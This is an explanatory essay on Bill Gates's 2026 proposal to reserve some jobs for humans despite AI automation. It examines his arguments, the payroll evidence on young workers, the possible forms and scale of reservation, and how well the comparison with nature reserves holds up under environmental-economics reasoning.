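# Bill Gates's "Human Reserved" Jobs Proposal and the Nature Reserve Comparison

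## The August 2026 essay and the reasoning behind the proposal

"Human Reserved" is Bill Gates's name for jobs or tasks that a society keeps for people even though machines could do them. Gates co-founded Microsoft and chairs the Gates Foundation, one of the world's largest funders of global health. He proposed the idea on 26 August 2026 in an essay on his website, Gates Notes, and compared it to a nature reserve, which is land that people could build on but choose to protect.

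Gates, who is 70, has worked full-time on philanthropy since 2008 and left Microsoft's board in 2020. His essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026), runs to nearly 6,000 words and covers much more than employment. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) lists the dangers he describes: permanent job losses, criminals with far more power to do harm, and AI companions that stunt children's development and crowd out human relationships. Gates also expects large benefits in medicine, farming, education and public services, and thinks governments are preparing for neither the benefits nor the dangers.

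Gates offers three proposals. The one he ranks highest is to create national bodies that can set priorities across government departments, and an international organisation that borrows from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the ozone treaties. Another is a tax on robots and on AI tokens, the small units of text that companies use to meter and bill AI services. He wants the tax to slow the replacement of workers a little and to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. The remaining proposal is Human Reserved.

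### How the argument reaches reserved jobs

Workers who lose their jobs to technology can already retrain, move to new industries, and receive welfare payments in the meantime. The economic case for Human Reserved holds only if these remedies fall short, and Gates devotes much of his writing about jobs to arguing that they will.

Gates begins by distinguishing AI from the United States' move from farm work to office work, which people often cite as reassurance because it happened without lasting mass unemployment. That shift took several generations and the new jobs needed human thinking, he argues in an abridged reprint of the essay, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*. AI, by contrast, "can replace and even exceed human cognition", a line that appears in Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026). If he is right, AI can do the kind of work that displaced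 people moved into last time.

Gates thinks AI could transform law, customer service, medicine, software and manufacturing over about a decade, partly because it runs on devices people already own and takes instructions in ordinary language. Nobody has to learn to use it as they once learned to use a PC. Robots are further behind, but he expects them to compete for some construction and hospitality tasks by the end of the decade. The breadth of the change probably matters more here than its pace. People who lose a job in one industry normally look for work in another, but Gates told The New York Times that AI's spread across the whole economy would leave little room for that, in an interview The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026).

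Even employers who would rather keep their staff come under pressure to automate. Gates describes a "vicious cycle", quoted in HRD's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work*, in which one company automates and cuts its prices, and its competitors have to follow or lose customers. Start-ups will automate even where established firms hold back. His example is a worker on $20 an hour who loses a job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. Voluntary restraint would therefore not last long, and any reservation would have to bind every firm in a market at once.

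In Gates's account, the biggest change for workers comes when AI can do a job with almost no errors. He makes this point most clearly in the long extracts that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio published as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026). As long as a system makes mistakes, a company has a reason to keep a person checking its output, known as a human in the loop. Once mistakes are rare enough, the checker only adds cost. Redmond Channel Partner points out that the case for a human in the loop therefore ends when the machine becomes reliable, whereas Human Reserved is meant to apply even then.

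Gates gives two reasons why retraining everyone would not be enough. First, the jobs most at risk are entry-level and mid-level, while most of the new ones will need skills that take years to acquire. Second, without intervention he expects "far fewer" new jobs than today's total employment, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*. Enough time and money could in principle fix the skills mismatch, but training cannot fix a shortage of jobs, and this shortage leads Gates to favor keeping existing jobs in human hands.

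Gates considers two other responses and rejects both. Slowing AI down everywhere would help, and he says he would likely support a credible global plan to do it, but he does not expect one. Paying people who have no work would replace their income, but he also regards employment as a key source of dignity and social connection, and he points to research linking factory closures in parts of the United States to opioid overdose deaths. He therefore asks which jobs machines should be allowed to take.

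Gates also argues for reserving some jobs on personal grounds. His father died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020, after professional caregivers had looked after him around the clock and had understood what he needed when he could no longer say it. Gates calls something in that care "irreplaceably human", and he would reserve work of this kind because the presence of a human being is part of its value. He would reserve other work on economic grounds, because the people who do it could not realistically move to other jobs. The economic argument depends largely on the prediction of mass job loss, whereas the personal argument would hold even if that prediction turned out to be wrong.

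Critics have disputed the prediction for years. When Gates proposed taxing robots in 2017, the economist James Bessen replied in Fortune that automation often increases employment, because it makes things cheaper and people buy more of them. Between 1810 and 1910, machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, but the number of textile workers grew because people were buying ten times as much cloth per head by 1910. Cash machines cut the staff of an average urban bank branch from 20 to 13, but banks then opened more branches and the total number of tellers rose.

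In both of Bessen's examples, people still had to do part of the work, which Gates thinks AI will change. A person had to do the last 2% of the work on the cloth, so more demand for cloth meant more demand for textile workers. If a machine does the whole job, more demand only means more machines. Gates partly accepts Bessen's argument for software engineering, where he expects lower costs to create new demand and soften the losses as long as people remain better at some tasks, such as design. Bessen notes that textile employment has been falling since the 1950s, by which time people had all the cloth they wanted. The disagreement is about how many jobs will keep a part that only people can do and how long demand for the product can keep growing, and history does not settle either question.

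### Early evidence from payroll records

Gates says that AI is already hitting white-collar jobs, though only "modestly". His evidence is that after generative AI spread, employment fell significantly among young workers in vulnerable occupations but not among their older colleagues. This is the best-known finding of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study first released in August 2025 and revised two weeks before Gates's essay appeared.

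They use records from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by language models. Then they compare workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

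Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups it grew by about 10%. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, there would be 110 young workers in them for every 100 at the start, but there were 89. That shortfall of 21 is 19% of 110, which is the study's headline figure. The study found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

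By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but those came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Treating 13%, 16% and 19% as a single series therefore overstates how fast the gap has grown.

The economists' own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), puts the other main result first in its title. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large drop in their employment barely changes the total.

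The gap comes from a fall in hiring, not from dismissals. Since 2022 young workers have become less likely to leave or lose a job, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The person Gates most wants to protect is a 55-year-old who has spent a whole career in construction, but the people affected so far are at the start of their careers. A rule that stops a firm from replacing its staff does little for a graduate whom the firm never hires. HRD does cite a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which employers named AI as a reason for more than 87,700 announced American layoffs in 2026, but employers may have their own motives for naming it.

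Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused. Differences in education complicate the interpretation most. When the researchers compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, the gap for young workers is about 18 percentage points. It shrinks to 9 once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8, no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, once they also account for interest rates and remote work. Something other than AI may be hurting young graduates. Alternatively, AI may be doing its damage in the jobs graduates take, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. Some divergence between the occupations also predates ChatGPT, and the gap is wider in the ADP data than in national surveys.

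Outside critics have blamed the gap on interest rates, overhiring by technology firms and a sluggish job market. Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away." The gap remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to assist their own work. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

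This evidence supports the word "modestly" quite well. It doesn't address the later steps of the argument, which concern machines whose work no one needs to check and an economy with permanently fewer jobs. For those steps, Gates relies on his own judgement of where the technology is going. He told The New York Times that he was staking everything he knows on this transition being different.

### Earlier versions of the idea

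The proposal's robot tax dates from 2017 and still has the same two purposes, to slow automation and to fund help for displaced workers. At the time, according to Bessen's summary, Gates expected those workers to retrain and move into health care, education and other fields that needed people. By 2026 he no longer believed retraining would be enough, and Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) presents this as his reason for proposing Human Reserved.

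Gates used the word "reserve" on The Tonight Show in early 2025. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *Bill Gates warns AI could replace most jobs* (2025), is dated 18 February 2025. Headlines focused on his prediction that AI would leave people unneeded "for most things". But Fortune also reported his qualification that "there will be some things that we reserve ourselves for", with professional baseball as the example. He said that making things, moving things and growing food would over time become solved problems.

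Baseball needs no law to keep machines out, since hardly anyone would pay to watch them play. Gates was then describing a pleasant future, with free medical advice, free tutoring and perhaps a working week of two or three days. The 2026 version needs rules because it covers work that employers are eager to automate. Gates told The New York Times that AI's recent progress had far surpassed his expectations, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had shocked him because coding is the subject he knows best. He also told GeekWire that the industry was crossing thresholds it had once called dangerous, including mass job loss, without stopping to think.

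### Gates's interests and the status of the proposal

Gates made his fortune at Microsoft, which is now racing to help corporate customers adopt AI, and OpenAI's leaders came to his house in 2022 to show him what became ChatGPT. AV Club's *Bill Gates has concerns about all this AI stuff* (2026) quotes him as saying that his views on AI "are not motivated by the potential to make money for myself". He concedes that his wealth and his record as an aggressive chief executive may make him a flawed messenger. Still, simple self-interest doesn't explain the proposal, because a tax on AI use and a ban on automating certain jobs would cost the companies that sell AI.

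Three weeks after the essay, the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion over two years to widen access to AI in health, education and farming (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*). Gates wants his tax to exempt uses of AI that make medicine and education cheaper, and his foundation funds such uses. This funding fits his view that AI will do more good than harm in poor countries, where doctors and teachers are scarce. It also means that he is promoting AI in some of the fields where he wants people to stay in charge.

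Human Reserved has no draft law. Gates introduces it as "an example of the kinds of ideas we'll need to consider" (The National, 2026). He leaves open who would decide which jobs qualify, by what criteria, how governments would stop companies from cheating, and what would happen to trade with countries that automate the same work. He told Axios that up to 40% of jobs might at first be reserved in an "extreme" version of the idea. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he has since urged American lawmakers to make AI their top priority.

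## Which work Gates would reserve, for how long, and how much

Gates gives a handful of examples of Human Reserved jobs in one short part of his essay, but no complete list. He added a few more in interviews published the same day. Commentators have since suggested others that he did not name.

### Where the examples come from

The Italian translation *L’era turbolenta dell’AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali* (Gates, 2026) includes the essay's full passage on reserved work, which opens with the paid caregivers who looked after Gates's father. Redmond Channel Partner quotes Gates in English as saying of their work, "No robot could or should have done it." Only the "should" is relevant to Human Reserved, because nobody would need a rule to keep robots out of work they could not do.

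Gates's other example from health care is clearer, because he grants that the machine is capable and objects anyway. He imagines a robot telling a patient that they have an incurable disease. "There's no technical reason why it couldn't," he writes in *Guest essay*, the abridged English reprint. "Yet it shouldn't." This conversation is one task within a doctor's job, whereas looking after Gates's father was the caregivers' whole occupation.

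Gates makes the economic case with the example of the 55-year-old construction worker. He says nobody can tell such a person to go and work in an elder care facility "and expect them to find it fulfilling". Yet elder care is also his example of work too human to hand to a robot. The jobs he would reserve on personal grounds may therefore not suit the people he would protect on economic grounds, which is presumably why he wants to reserve jobs on both grounds.

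The passage's other fields are education and mental health care, where Gates expects a person to stay in charge and use the technology to do more.

In his interview with Axios, Gates also "floated" childcare and jury service as things humans are clearly better suited for. He gave manufacturing workers late in their careers as another example and broadened mental health care to health care in general. All of this is the reporter's paraphrase except for a few quoted words, so the phrase "clearly better suited" may not be Gates's own. The phrase has the same problem as "could" in the remark about his father, because employers have a reason to keep people where they really are better, even without a rule. In the New York Times interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, Gates returned to caregivers as his example of a deeply personal role.

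Francis Fong added palliative care, which often appears alongside these, in *The Human Reserved imperative*, an article in Hong Kong's The Standard that groups it with childcare and jury service. It is a natural addition because it is close to the care Gates's father received, but it is not in Gates's essay. Redmond Channel Partner also illustrates the principle with two hypothetical cases that Gates has not proposed: a diagnostic system more accurate than the average physician, and a building system safer and cheaper than a human crew.

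Gates expects sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work to be among the first jobs affected, followed by loan assessment, data analysis and patient triage, but he suggests reserving none of them. Some might still pass his economic test, since a 55-year-old paralegal may find it no easier to start again than a 55-year-old builder. Either Gates thinks office workers can change jobs more easily, which he doesn't argue, or his examples are only a sample of what the test would cover. The second seems more likely, because he introduces the builder with "for example".

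### Permanent, phased and mixed

Gates described two versions of the idea to Axios. The first is permanent reservation, under which "forever this job is done by humans". The second is phased reservation, which temporarily protects workers who realistically cannot change careers. Fields such as education, where people and AI work together, fit neither version well, and ThePrint's *Bill Gates wants job reservation for humans in the AI era* (2026) treats them as a separate hybrid category.

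| Work | Who named it, and where | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Care like that which Gates's father received | Gates, essay | Permanent |
| Telling a patient of an incurable disease | Gates, essay | Permanent |
| Childcare | Gates, interview with Axios | Permanent |
| Jury service | Gates, interview with Axios | Permanent |
| Construction workers late in their careers | Gates, essay | Phased |
| Manufacturing workers late in their careers | Gates, interview with Axios | Phased |
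| Education | Gates, essay, and interview with Axios | Mixed |
| Mental health care | Gates, essay | Mixed |
| Health care in general | Gates, interview with Axios | Mixed |
| Palliative care | Fong | Permanent, if it belongs at all |

Gates specifies an arrangement only for the manufacturing workers and the mixed fields. The arrangements for other work follow from his reasons. An objection to having a robot break terrible news does not weaken as robots improve, so a rule based on it has no natural end date. But the difficulty of retraining a particular generation of builders ends when that generation retires.

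**Permanent reservation** would be the simplest kind to state. The law would name a job or task that machines may not do, however good they become. How much employment this protects depends heavily on whether the law names a job or a task. Suppose a hospital doctor spends two hours of a 40-hour week giving patients grave news. If the law reserves only those conversations and machines take over everything else, the hospital will have enough reserved work for only one doctor for every twenty it used to employ. Reserving the care of people with advanced dementia would protect whole jobs, because the reserved part is most of the work. Keeping machines off juries may be wise, but it would protect no jobs, because jurors are citizens doing a short public duty.

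**Phased reservation** would slow automation without stopping it. Gates suggests protecting certain jobs straight away, letting AI into them "slowly over years or decades", and promising to keep some of them for people. He gives no timetable. A government might, for example, let machines do 10% of the work on building sites in the first year and raise the limit by five percentage points each year, which would let them do all of it by year nineteen. To keep some jobs for people, the government would have to stop raising the limit earlier, say at 80% in year fifteen.

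The essay and the Axios interview suggest different ways of phasing. In the essay Gates talks about setting aside jobs, which suggests a limit on machines across an occupation. Axios describes protection for workers, which could mean a guarantee to the people who hold the jobs today. Under a limit on machines, a building firm would still have to hire young people to do the human share, but under a personal guarantee it could automate each post as its holder retired and never hire another apprentice. The guarantee would therefore do nothing for the young people whose hiring has already fallen. Either policy would protect the 55-year-old. If the retirement age is 67, that worker needs protection for twelve years and a 45-year-old for twenty-two, so "years or decades" is about the right range.

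Gates expects robots to reach building sites by the end of the decade. If he is right, a government that wants to reserve builders' jobs before then would have to pass the law within about four years of his essay. A government that waited for layoffs to begin would be protecting an occupation that had already started to shrink.

In **mixed fields**, the profession might be protected while its members use AI to improve their output. Gates told Axios that "you wouldn't want to completely ban" AI in education and health care. Elsewhere in the essay, he describes how these fields might use it. In schools, AI would show teachers where the class as a whole is struggling and free them to work with pupils individually or in small groups. It would give full explanations to a pupil meeting an idea for the first time. Later, when checking the pupil's understanding, it would withhold the answer so that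 the pupil had to work it out. In mental health care, AI could help people recognise warning signs, suggest evidence-based coping strategies, and work alongside a human professional. Gates also mentions Viz.ai, a system that analyses scans for strokes and other emergencies and helps medical teams coordinate treatment. Nearly 2,000 American hospitals use it.

This may seem inconsistent with Gates's prediction on The Tonight Show in 2025, a year and a half earlier, that within a decade people would not be needed for most things. Huddleston, in *Bill Gates*, reports that Gates gave "a great doctor" and "a great teacher" as examples of expertise that was still rare. The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens* calls the new position striking for someone who had predicted that AI would replace both. But the two statements are compatible, because Gates can predict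 that machines will be able to do a job and still propose that people not let them do it. If anything, the prediction makes the proposal necessary, since teachers would not need protecting if no machine could replace them.

A mixed field's effect on employment is much less certain than its effect on the character of the work. If AI lets a counsellor treat twice as many patients, a town can have twice as much counselling or half as many counsellors, and a rule that a human must be in charge permits both. Gates points out that most communities have too few counsellors, psychiatrists and addiction specialists, so in mental health the extra capacity would probably go to people who now get no help. A field without such a shortage could stay under human direction and still lose a large part of its staff.

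Gates proposes a tax on AI tokens and robots across the economy and, separately, a restriction on automating reserved work. The Next Web conflates the two when it says that his mechanism is "tax rather than prohibition". The tax would make automation more expensive, but an employer willing to pay could still automate. For reserved work, the Philadelphia Inquirer reports him as saying that some jobs "should be prohibited from being replaced by AI", and his essay asks how to stop companies from getting around the rules and using robots anyway, a question that a tax alone would not raise in the same form.

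### Why one country's list need not be another's

Gates expects the boundary to vary by place and over time. His example is care for the elderly, the work he seems to feel most strongly about. "Some countries might insist on having humans take care of the elderly," he writes, as quoted by The National. Japan, with a shrinking workforce and too few young people to look after the old, "may welcome a care-giving robot".

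The two cases differ in what happens without the robot, even though anything irreplaceably human in the care of Gates's father would presumably be just as human in Osaka as in Seattle. An American family that can hire caregivers around the clock is choosing between a person and a machine, but an old person in a country short of caregivers may be choosing between a machine and nobody. Gates makes this comparison himself when he discusses AI companions. He says an AI might be the only contact with the outside world for isolated old people and those who cannot easily get about, and that this would still be better than nothing.

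The Japanese example therefore limits the personal grounds for reserving work, because a ban on care robots gives people human care only if there are enough caregivers. Where there are too few, the ban leaves some patients without help. These will often be patients from poor families, since wealthy families can find caregivers even in a shortage. Gates frames the choice as a national one and doesn't discuss this difference, but a government could address it by reserving elder care only where it has enough staff, or by allowing robots to cover nights and do the lifting while people do the rest. Either approach would make elder care a mixed field instead of a permanent reservation.

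It also shows that a country's circumstances affect the two reasons differently. A shortage of workers weakens the economic reason for reserving a job, since displaced people can find other work. The personal reason still applies, but acting on it becomes more expensive. A country with many unemployed builders and an ageing population would have good reason to reserve construction but might still want robots in its care homes, at least if Gates is right that the builders won't want to work there.

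### What the 40% figure means

Gates has tried to work out what share of jobs a government could plausibly reserve for humans. He told Axios in August 2026 that "in a very extreme form of it," he could imagine reserving 40% of jobs initially, but "that's as high as I can get." He had found even that number harder to reach than he expected.

So 40% is a ceiling that applies at the start of an extreme version of the policy, one Gates describes without clearly endorsing. Dastin, who interviewed him for Reuters, reports it as something closer to advice, writing that society "should reserve up to 40% of current jobs for humans". Those are Dastin's words, and the direct quotations in Axios are better evidence of what Gates meant. Fong goes further and presents 40% as what governments could "realistically" reserve. The Reuters wording does make clear that the 40% is a share of the jobs that exist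 today, not of whatever smaller number may exist later.

The word "initially" fits a plan in which some reservations are phased out. If permanent reservations covered 15% of today's jobs and phased ones covered another 25%, with the phased protection ending evenly over twenty years, the reserved share would fall from 40% to 27.5% after ten years and 15% after twenty. Gates has given no such breakdown, but any figure that includes late-career builders and factory workers has to shrink as they retire, unless governments keep adding new groups.

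The other 60% of jobs would not necessarily disappear. The Next Web fairly describes that majority as "left to whatever happens to it", since employers would be free to automate those jobs but in many cases might not. Gates clearly expects much unreserved work to survive. He recalls that American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 and says AI may not push it that high, which would make no sense if he thought only reserved jobs would be left.

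The work Gates would close to machines for good would not add up to anything like 40%. Jury service adds no jobs, and breaking bad news takes up only a small part of a doctor's week. Dementia care and childcare are whole occupations, but they employ far fewer than two in every five workers. A reservation for builders and factory workers near retirement would cover only the older part of each workforce. Getting close to 40% would require counting everyone in the mixed fields, including every teacher, nurse and doctor, and probably extending the phased reservations to workers of all ages and to occupations Gates has not named, which helps explain why he found the number hard to reach. Counting the mixed fields would also change what "reserved" means, because a nurse whose hospital has automated half the work on the ward would count the same as a caregiver whose work no machine may touch.

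### Spreading the remaining work

Gates told GeekWire that he had explored with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to raise the human share to 40% by using shorter workdays and earlier retirement to spread out the remaining work.

Take 100 workers with an average week of 38 hours, who together work 3,800 hours. If the government reserves 30% of those hours, people keep 1,140. At 38 hours a week that is enough work for 30 people. Cut the week to 28.5 hours and the same 1,140 hours employ 40. The share of workers in reserved jobs equals the share of hours reserved, multiplied by the old working week and divided by the new one:

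$$30\% \times \frac{38}{28.5} = 40\%$$

The amount of human work has not changed. Machines may still take 70% of the hours, but more people share the rest. Reserving 40% of jobs therefore equals reserving 40% of work only if the working week stays the same length. It is unclear whether the 40% ceiling Gates gave Axios assumes shorter hours. If it does, the share of work he thinks governments could reserve is lower than 40%.

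The less work a government reserves, the shorter the working week has to be to employ the same number of people. With 35% of hours reserved, a week of about 33 hours employs 40 of the 100 workers. With 20% reserved, the week has to fall to 19 hours. In 2023 Gates said on Trevor Noah's podcast that society might eventually reach a three-day week, and that "the purpose of life is not just to do jobs", according to Fortune (2025). If people normally worked three-fifths of a 38-hour week, reserving 24% of hours would employ 40 of the 100 workers. But Gates was talking then about what people might do with more leisure, while he is now looking for a way to ration jobs.

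The obvious difficulty is that a worker who goes from 38 hours a week to 28.5 at the same hourly rate loses a quarter of their wages. To keep weekly pay level, employers in reserved fields would have to raise the hourly rate by a third, for work they would already like to automate.

Earlier retirement reduces the number of people who need reserved jobs, but doesn't change how many of those jobs exist at any one time. If everyone works from 22 to 67 and each age group is the same size, retiring at 62 instead would reduce 100 workers to about 89, and 30 full-time jobs would employ 34% of them instead of 30%. To reach 40% through earlier retirement alone, people would have to stop work just before they turned 56. Gates's 55-year-old builder would then be less than a year from a pension and would hardly need to retrain. A gentler way to reach 40% is to combine retirement at 62 with a 32-hour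 week, or four eight-hour days. However, that is 40% of a smaller workforce, equal to about 36% of the original number of jobs. Someone would also have to pay for the five extra years of retirement.

All this assumes that workers can divide a job freely, which is truer of some reserved work than others. Looking after one person around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires between four and five caregivers on 38-hour weeks or about six on 28.5-hour weeks. The shorter week therefore creates jobs, but each caregiver spends less time with the patient. The understanding that Gates valued in his father's caregivers presumably comes from long acquaintance. A larger team can share what it knows up to a point, but the more caregivers a government divides the work among to create jobs, the more it risks losing the understanding that made the work worth reserving.

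In a country like Japan, the shorter week would worsen the shortage of caregivers. Employers there would need 133 caregivers to provide the hours that 100 provide now. Gates thinks such a country might welcome the robots because it has too few caregivers.

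## How far the comparison with nature reserves holds

Gates likes the name Human Reserved because it reminds him of nature reserves. HRD quotes him describing them as places "where we could put buildings and roads" but where "we choose not to because the loss would be too great". Axios, paraphrasing him, calls the two ideas only loosely analogous.

Gates uses the comparison to argue that being able to do something does not settle whether to do it. Countries could build on their national parks but have decided not to. Anyone who thinks a cheaper machine must always replace a worker has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't justify building a road through every park. Redmond Channel Partner concludes that automation then becomes a political and cultural question instead of an engineering one.

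This conclusion is fairly weak, though, because parks prove only that societies sometimes turn down a gain, and most land is still open to development. Joppa and Pfaff (2009), in *High and Far*, put the share of the world's land inside protected areas at about 13%. Gates's ceiling of 40% of jobs is about three times that. Whether a particular job belongs in the reserve depends on how large the loss would be, and economists have spent decades working out how to compare such losses with the gains from development.

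### What counts as a loss

In 1958 the economists John Krutilla and Otto Eckstein compared rival plans for dams in Hells Canyon, a gorge on the Snake River in the American north-west. They counted electricity, flood control and navigation, but treated the beauty of the wilderness as outside economics. Krutilla later regretted this, according to Banzhaf's *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (2016). In "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967), Krutilla argued that if people feel poorer when a canyon disappears, their loss is as economic as a loss of electricity. Some people value a wild place simply because it exists, and economists now call this existence value.

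Redmond Channel Partner describes a reserve as a choice of something more valuable than economic activity. Gates also separates the two when he defends his tax on AI and robots, saying in the abridged essay that society will be able to afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. Krutilla would have put both in the same calculation, and by that accounting keeping people employed may not be inefficient. In Gates's example, a worker is paid $20 an hour and a robot costs $10. Replacing the worker is wasteful if keeping them is worth more than $10 an hour to the customer, the worker and everyone else combined. If it is worth less, keeping them is a real cost, even if the job is called a reserve.

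Krutilla (1967) also worried about making such decisions one at a time, warning that a public agency that sides with the majority in every case will eventually extinguish all the places a minority treasures. The ecologist Aldo Leopold, whom Banzhaf quotes, made a similar point about a neighbourhood with six vacant lots where children play ball. Building on the first five might be development, but building on the sixth would be "stupidity". Automation also proceeds one firm and one task at a time. If one hospital lets a machine deliver bad news, patients can go elsewhere until every other hospital does the same. This is a good reason to decide on a total, as Gates tries to do with his 40%, and not just to judge each job separately.

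Another part of Krutilla's case applies less well to jobs. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) argued that the benefit of a dam in Hells Canyon would shrink over time. The dam's benefit is the money it saves compared with the next-cheapest source of power, and new technology keeps making that source cheaper. Meanwhile, rising incomes increase demand for wilderness, which nobody can manufacture.

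Human attention could become more valuable in the same way if machines make most other things cheap. But technology also increases the gain from replacing workers, which is the equivalent of developing the land. If the cost of the robot falls from $10 to $4 an hour, the saving from replacing a $20-an-hour worker rises from $10 to $16. Reserving a job would therefore probably become more expensive over time, unlike preserving Hells Canyon, which became relatively cheaper each year.

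### The value of keeping the choice open

Governments often won't know how great a loss would be until after it has happened. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this uncertainty can be a reason to wait even when development looks better today. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model in its simplest form. An owner can develop a piece of land now or in a second period, and cannot undo development. Nobody knows what the land will be worth in its natural state in the second period until that period begins. Only an owner who has waited can use that information.

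The owner should preserve the land for now if

$$K + O > G$$

*G* is the total gain from developing now. *K* is the expected value of preserving the land for good. *O* is the value of keeping the choice open, which the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, writes in this form:

$$O = E[\max(D_1 - V_1,\ 0)]$$

Here *D*₁ is the gain from development in the second period, *V*₁ is the value of preservation in that period, and *E* means the average over all possible outcomes. The maximum appears because the owner will switch to development only if *D*₁ is greater than *V*₁.

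Suppose a country is deciding whether to let machines take over its care homes. The figures here are invented and in billions of dollars. Automation would bring a gain of 40 in the first decade and 60 in the second, so *G* is 100. Keeping human staff is worth 20 in the first decade. In the second, it is equally likely to turn out to be worth 120, if residents do far worse without people, or 20, if they do not. The average is 70, so *K* is 90. Since *K* is less than *G*, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor automation.

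That analysis leaves out the government's ability to change its mind. If human staff turn out to be worth only 20, it can automate in the second decade and gain 60 instead, which is 40 more. The chance of this is one in two, so *O* is 20. Waiting is therefore worth 110, and the government should keep the human staff for now.

But a permanent ban is worth only 90 in this example, less than either waiting or automating at once. More generally, the OECD says that waiting is better than committing to preserve forever, as long as development might later prove the better choice. The value of keeping options open is therefore an argument for reservations that a government reviews, not for permanent ones, which have to be justified by the size of the loss itself.

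The result also depends heavily on automation being hard to undo. Fisher and colleagues observed that much of the conflict between preservation and development would vanish if people could reverse development. Suppose the government can automate now and, if human care proves valuable, rebuild the workforce after ten years at a cost of *R*. Automating now is then worth

$$40 + \tfrac{1}{2}(120 - R) + \tfrac{1}{2}(60) = 130 - \tfrac{R}{2}$$

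which is more than 110 unless *R* exceeds 40. So the reservation makes sense only if rebuilding the workforce would cost more than the entire gain from automation in the first decade.

### Can a lost occupation come back?

An occupation does not go extinct the way a species does. People still weave cloth by hand, though machines do nearly all the work. A government can also switch off a machine more easily than it can restore a flooded canyon. But the OECD notes that irreversibility comes in degrees. A forest that grows back after farming may look like the old one but have a different ecology. Similarly, people might revive an occupation under its old name without recovering the skill it once involved.

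How hard it is to revive an occupation depends largely on training. If builders start work at 20 and retire at 67, and firms stop hiring today, the youngest builder in 20 years will be 40, and there will still be plenty of people to teach apprentices. After 47 years, no working builders will be left to teach them. The fall in hiring of young Americans in exposed occupations is therefore more worrying than the total number of jobs suggests, because an occupation can lose its future teachers while most of its present workers are still employed. Firms will also design buildings and schedules around machines, and customers will get used to lower prices, so a government that wants to bring people back may get little support from either.

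Some occupations are also much harder to rebuild than others. A new caregiver can usually start after weeks or months of training, while a specialist doctor needs more than a decade. The argument from irreversibility is therefore weak for elder care, the work Gates most wants to reserve, and much stronger for medicine, where he would allow AI. The argument is also stronger for individuals than for occupations. A 55-year-old builder who loses a career is unlikely to get it back even if the trade recovers, and a person with dementia cannot relive their last year with different care.

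Waiting is also worthless if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Ecologists can study a forest while it stands, but a country that bans care robots will not find out how good they are unless it allows trials or watches another country, such as Japan.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, as the OECD points out about global warming. If a diagnostic system were more accurate than the average doctor, some patients would die because of missed diagnoses while the government waited to make a permanent decision.

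Few studies estimate how much the value of waiting matters in practice. The OECD cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Corrigan and colleagues found a much larger effect in 2008, when they surveyed 158 people about improving the water in an Iowa lake. The chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of the average amount people would pay. For reserved jobs, the Costa Rican result suggests starting with the simpler question of how much people value having a person do the work.

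### How reserves fall short

A reserve makes a difference only if somebody would otherwise have built on the land, farmed it or cut down its trees. Joppa and Pfaff examined how likely this was in all 147 countries with at least 100 square kilometres of protected land. They divided each country into one-kilometre squares and used a statistical model to see which features predicted protection. If governments had chosen representative land, features such as steepness would not have predicted which squares were protected.

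Joppa and Pfaff found that most countries had protected land that was high, steep and remote. They found the same pattern when they compared the strictest reserves with the others.

| Feature | Countries where protected land has more of it than other land | Countries where strict reserves have more of it than other reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from roads | 108 of 134 | 63 of 101 |
| Distance from cities | 107 of 140 | 60 of 99 |
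| Steepness | 107 of 132 | 67 of 95 |
| Elevation | 88 of 140 | 64 of 96 |

The totals differ because the table leaves out countries where a feature made no statistically significant difference. In the median country, the predicted probability of protection, based only on such features, was three times as high for protected land as for unprotected land. The equivalent ratio for strict reserves against the rest was 1.3, which indicates a much smaller bias. Joppa and Pfaff suggest that cost is one reason, since land that nobody wants is cheap to protect.

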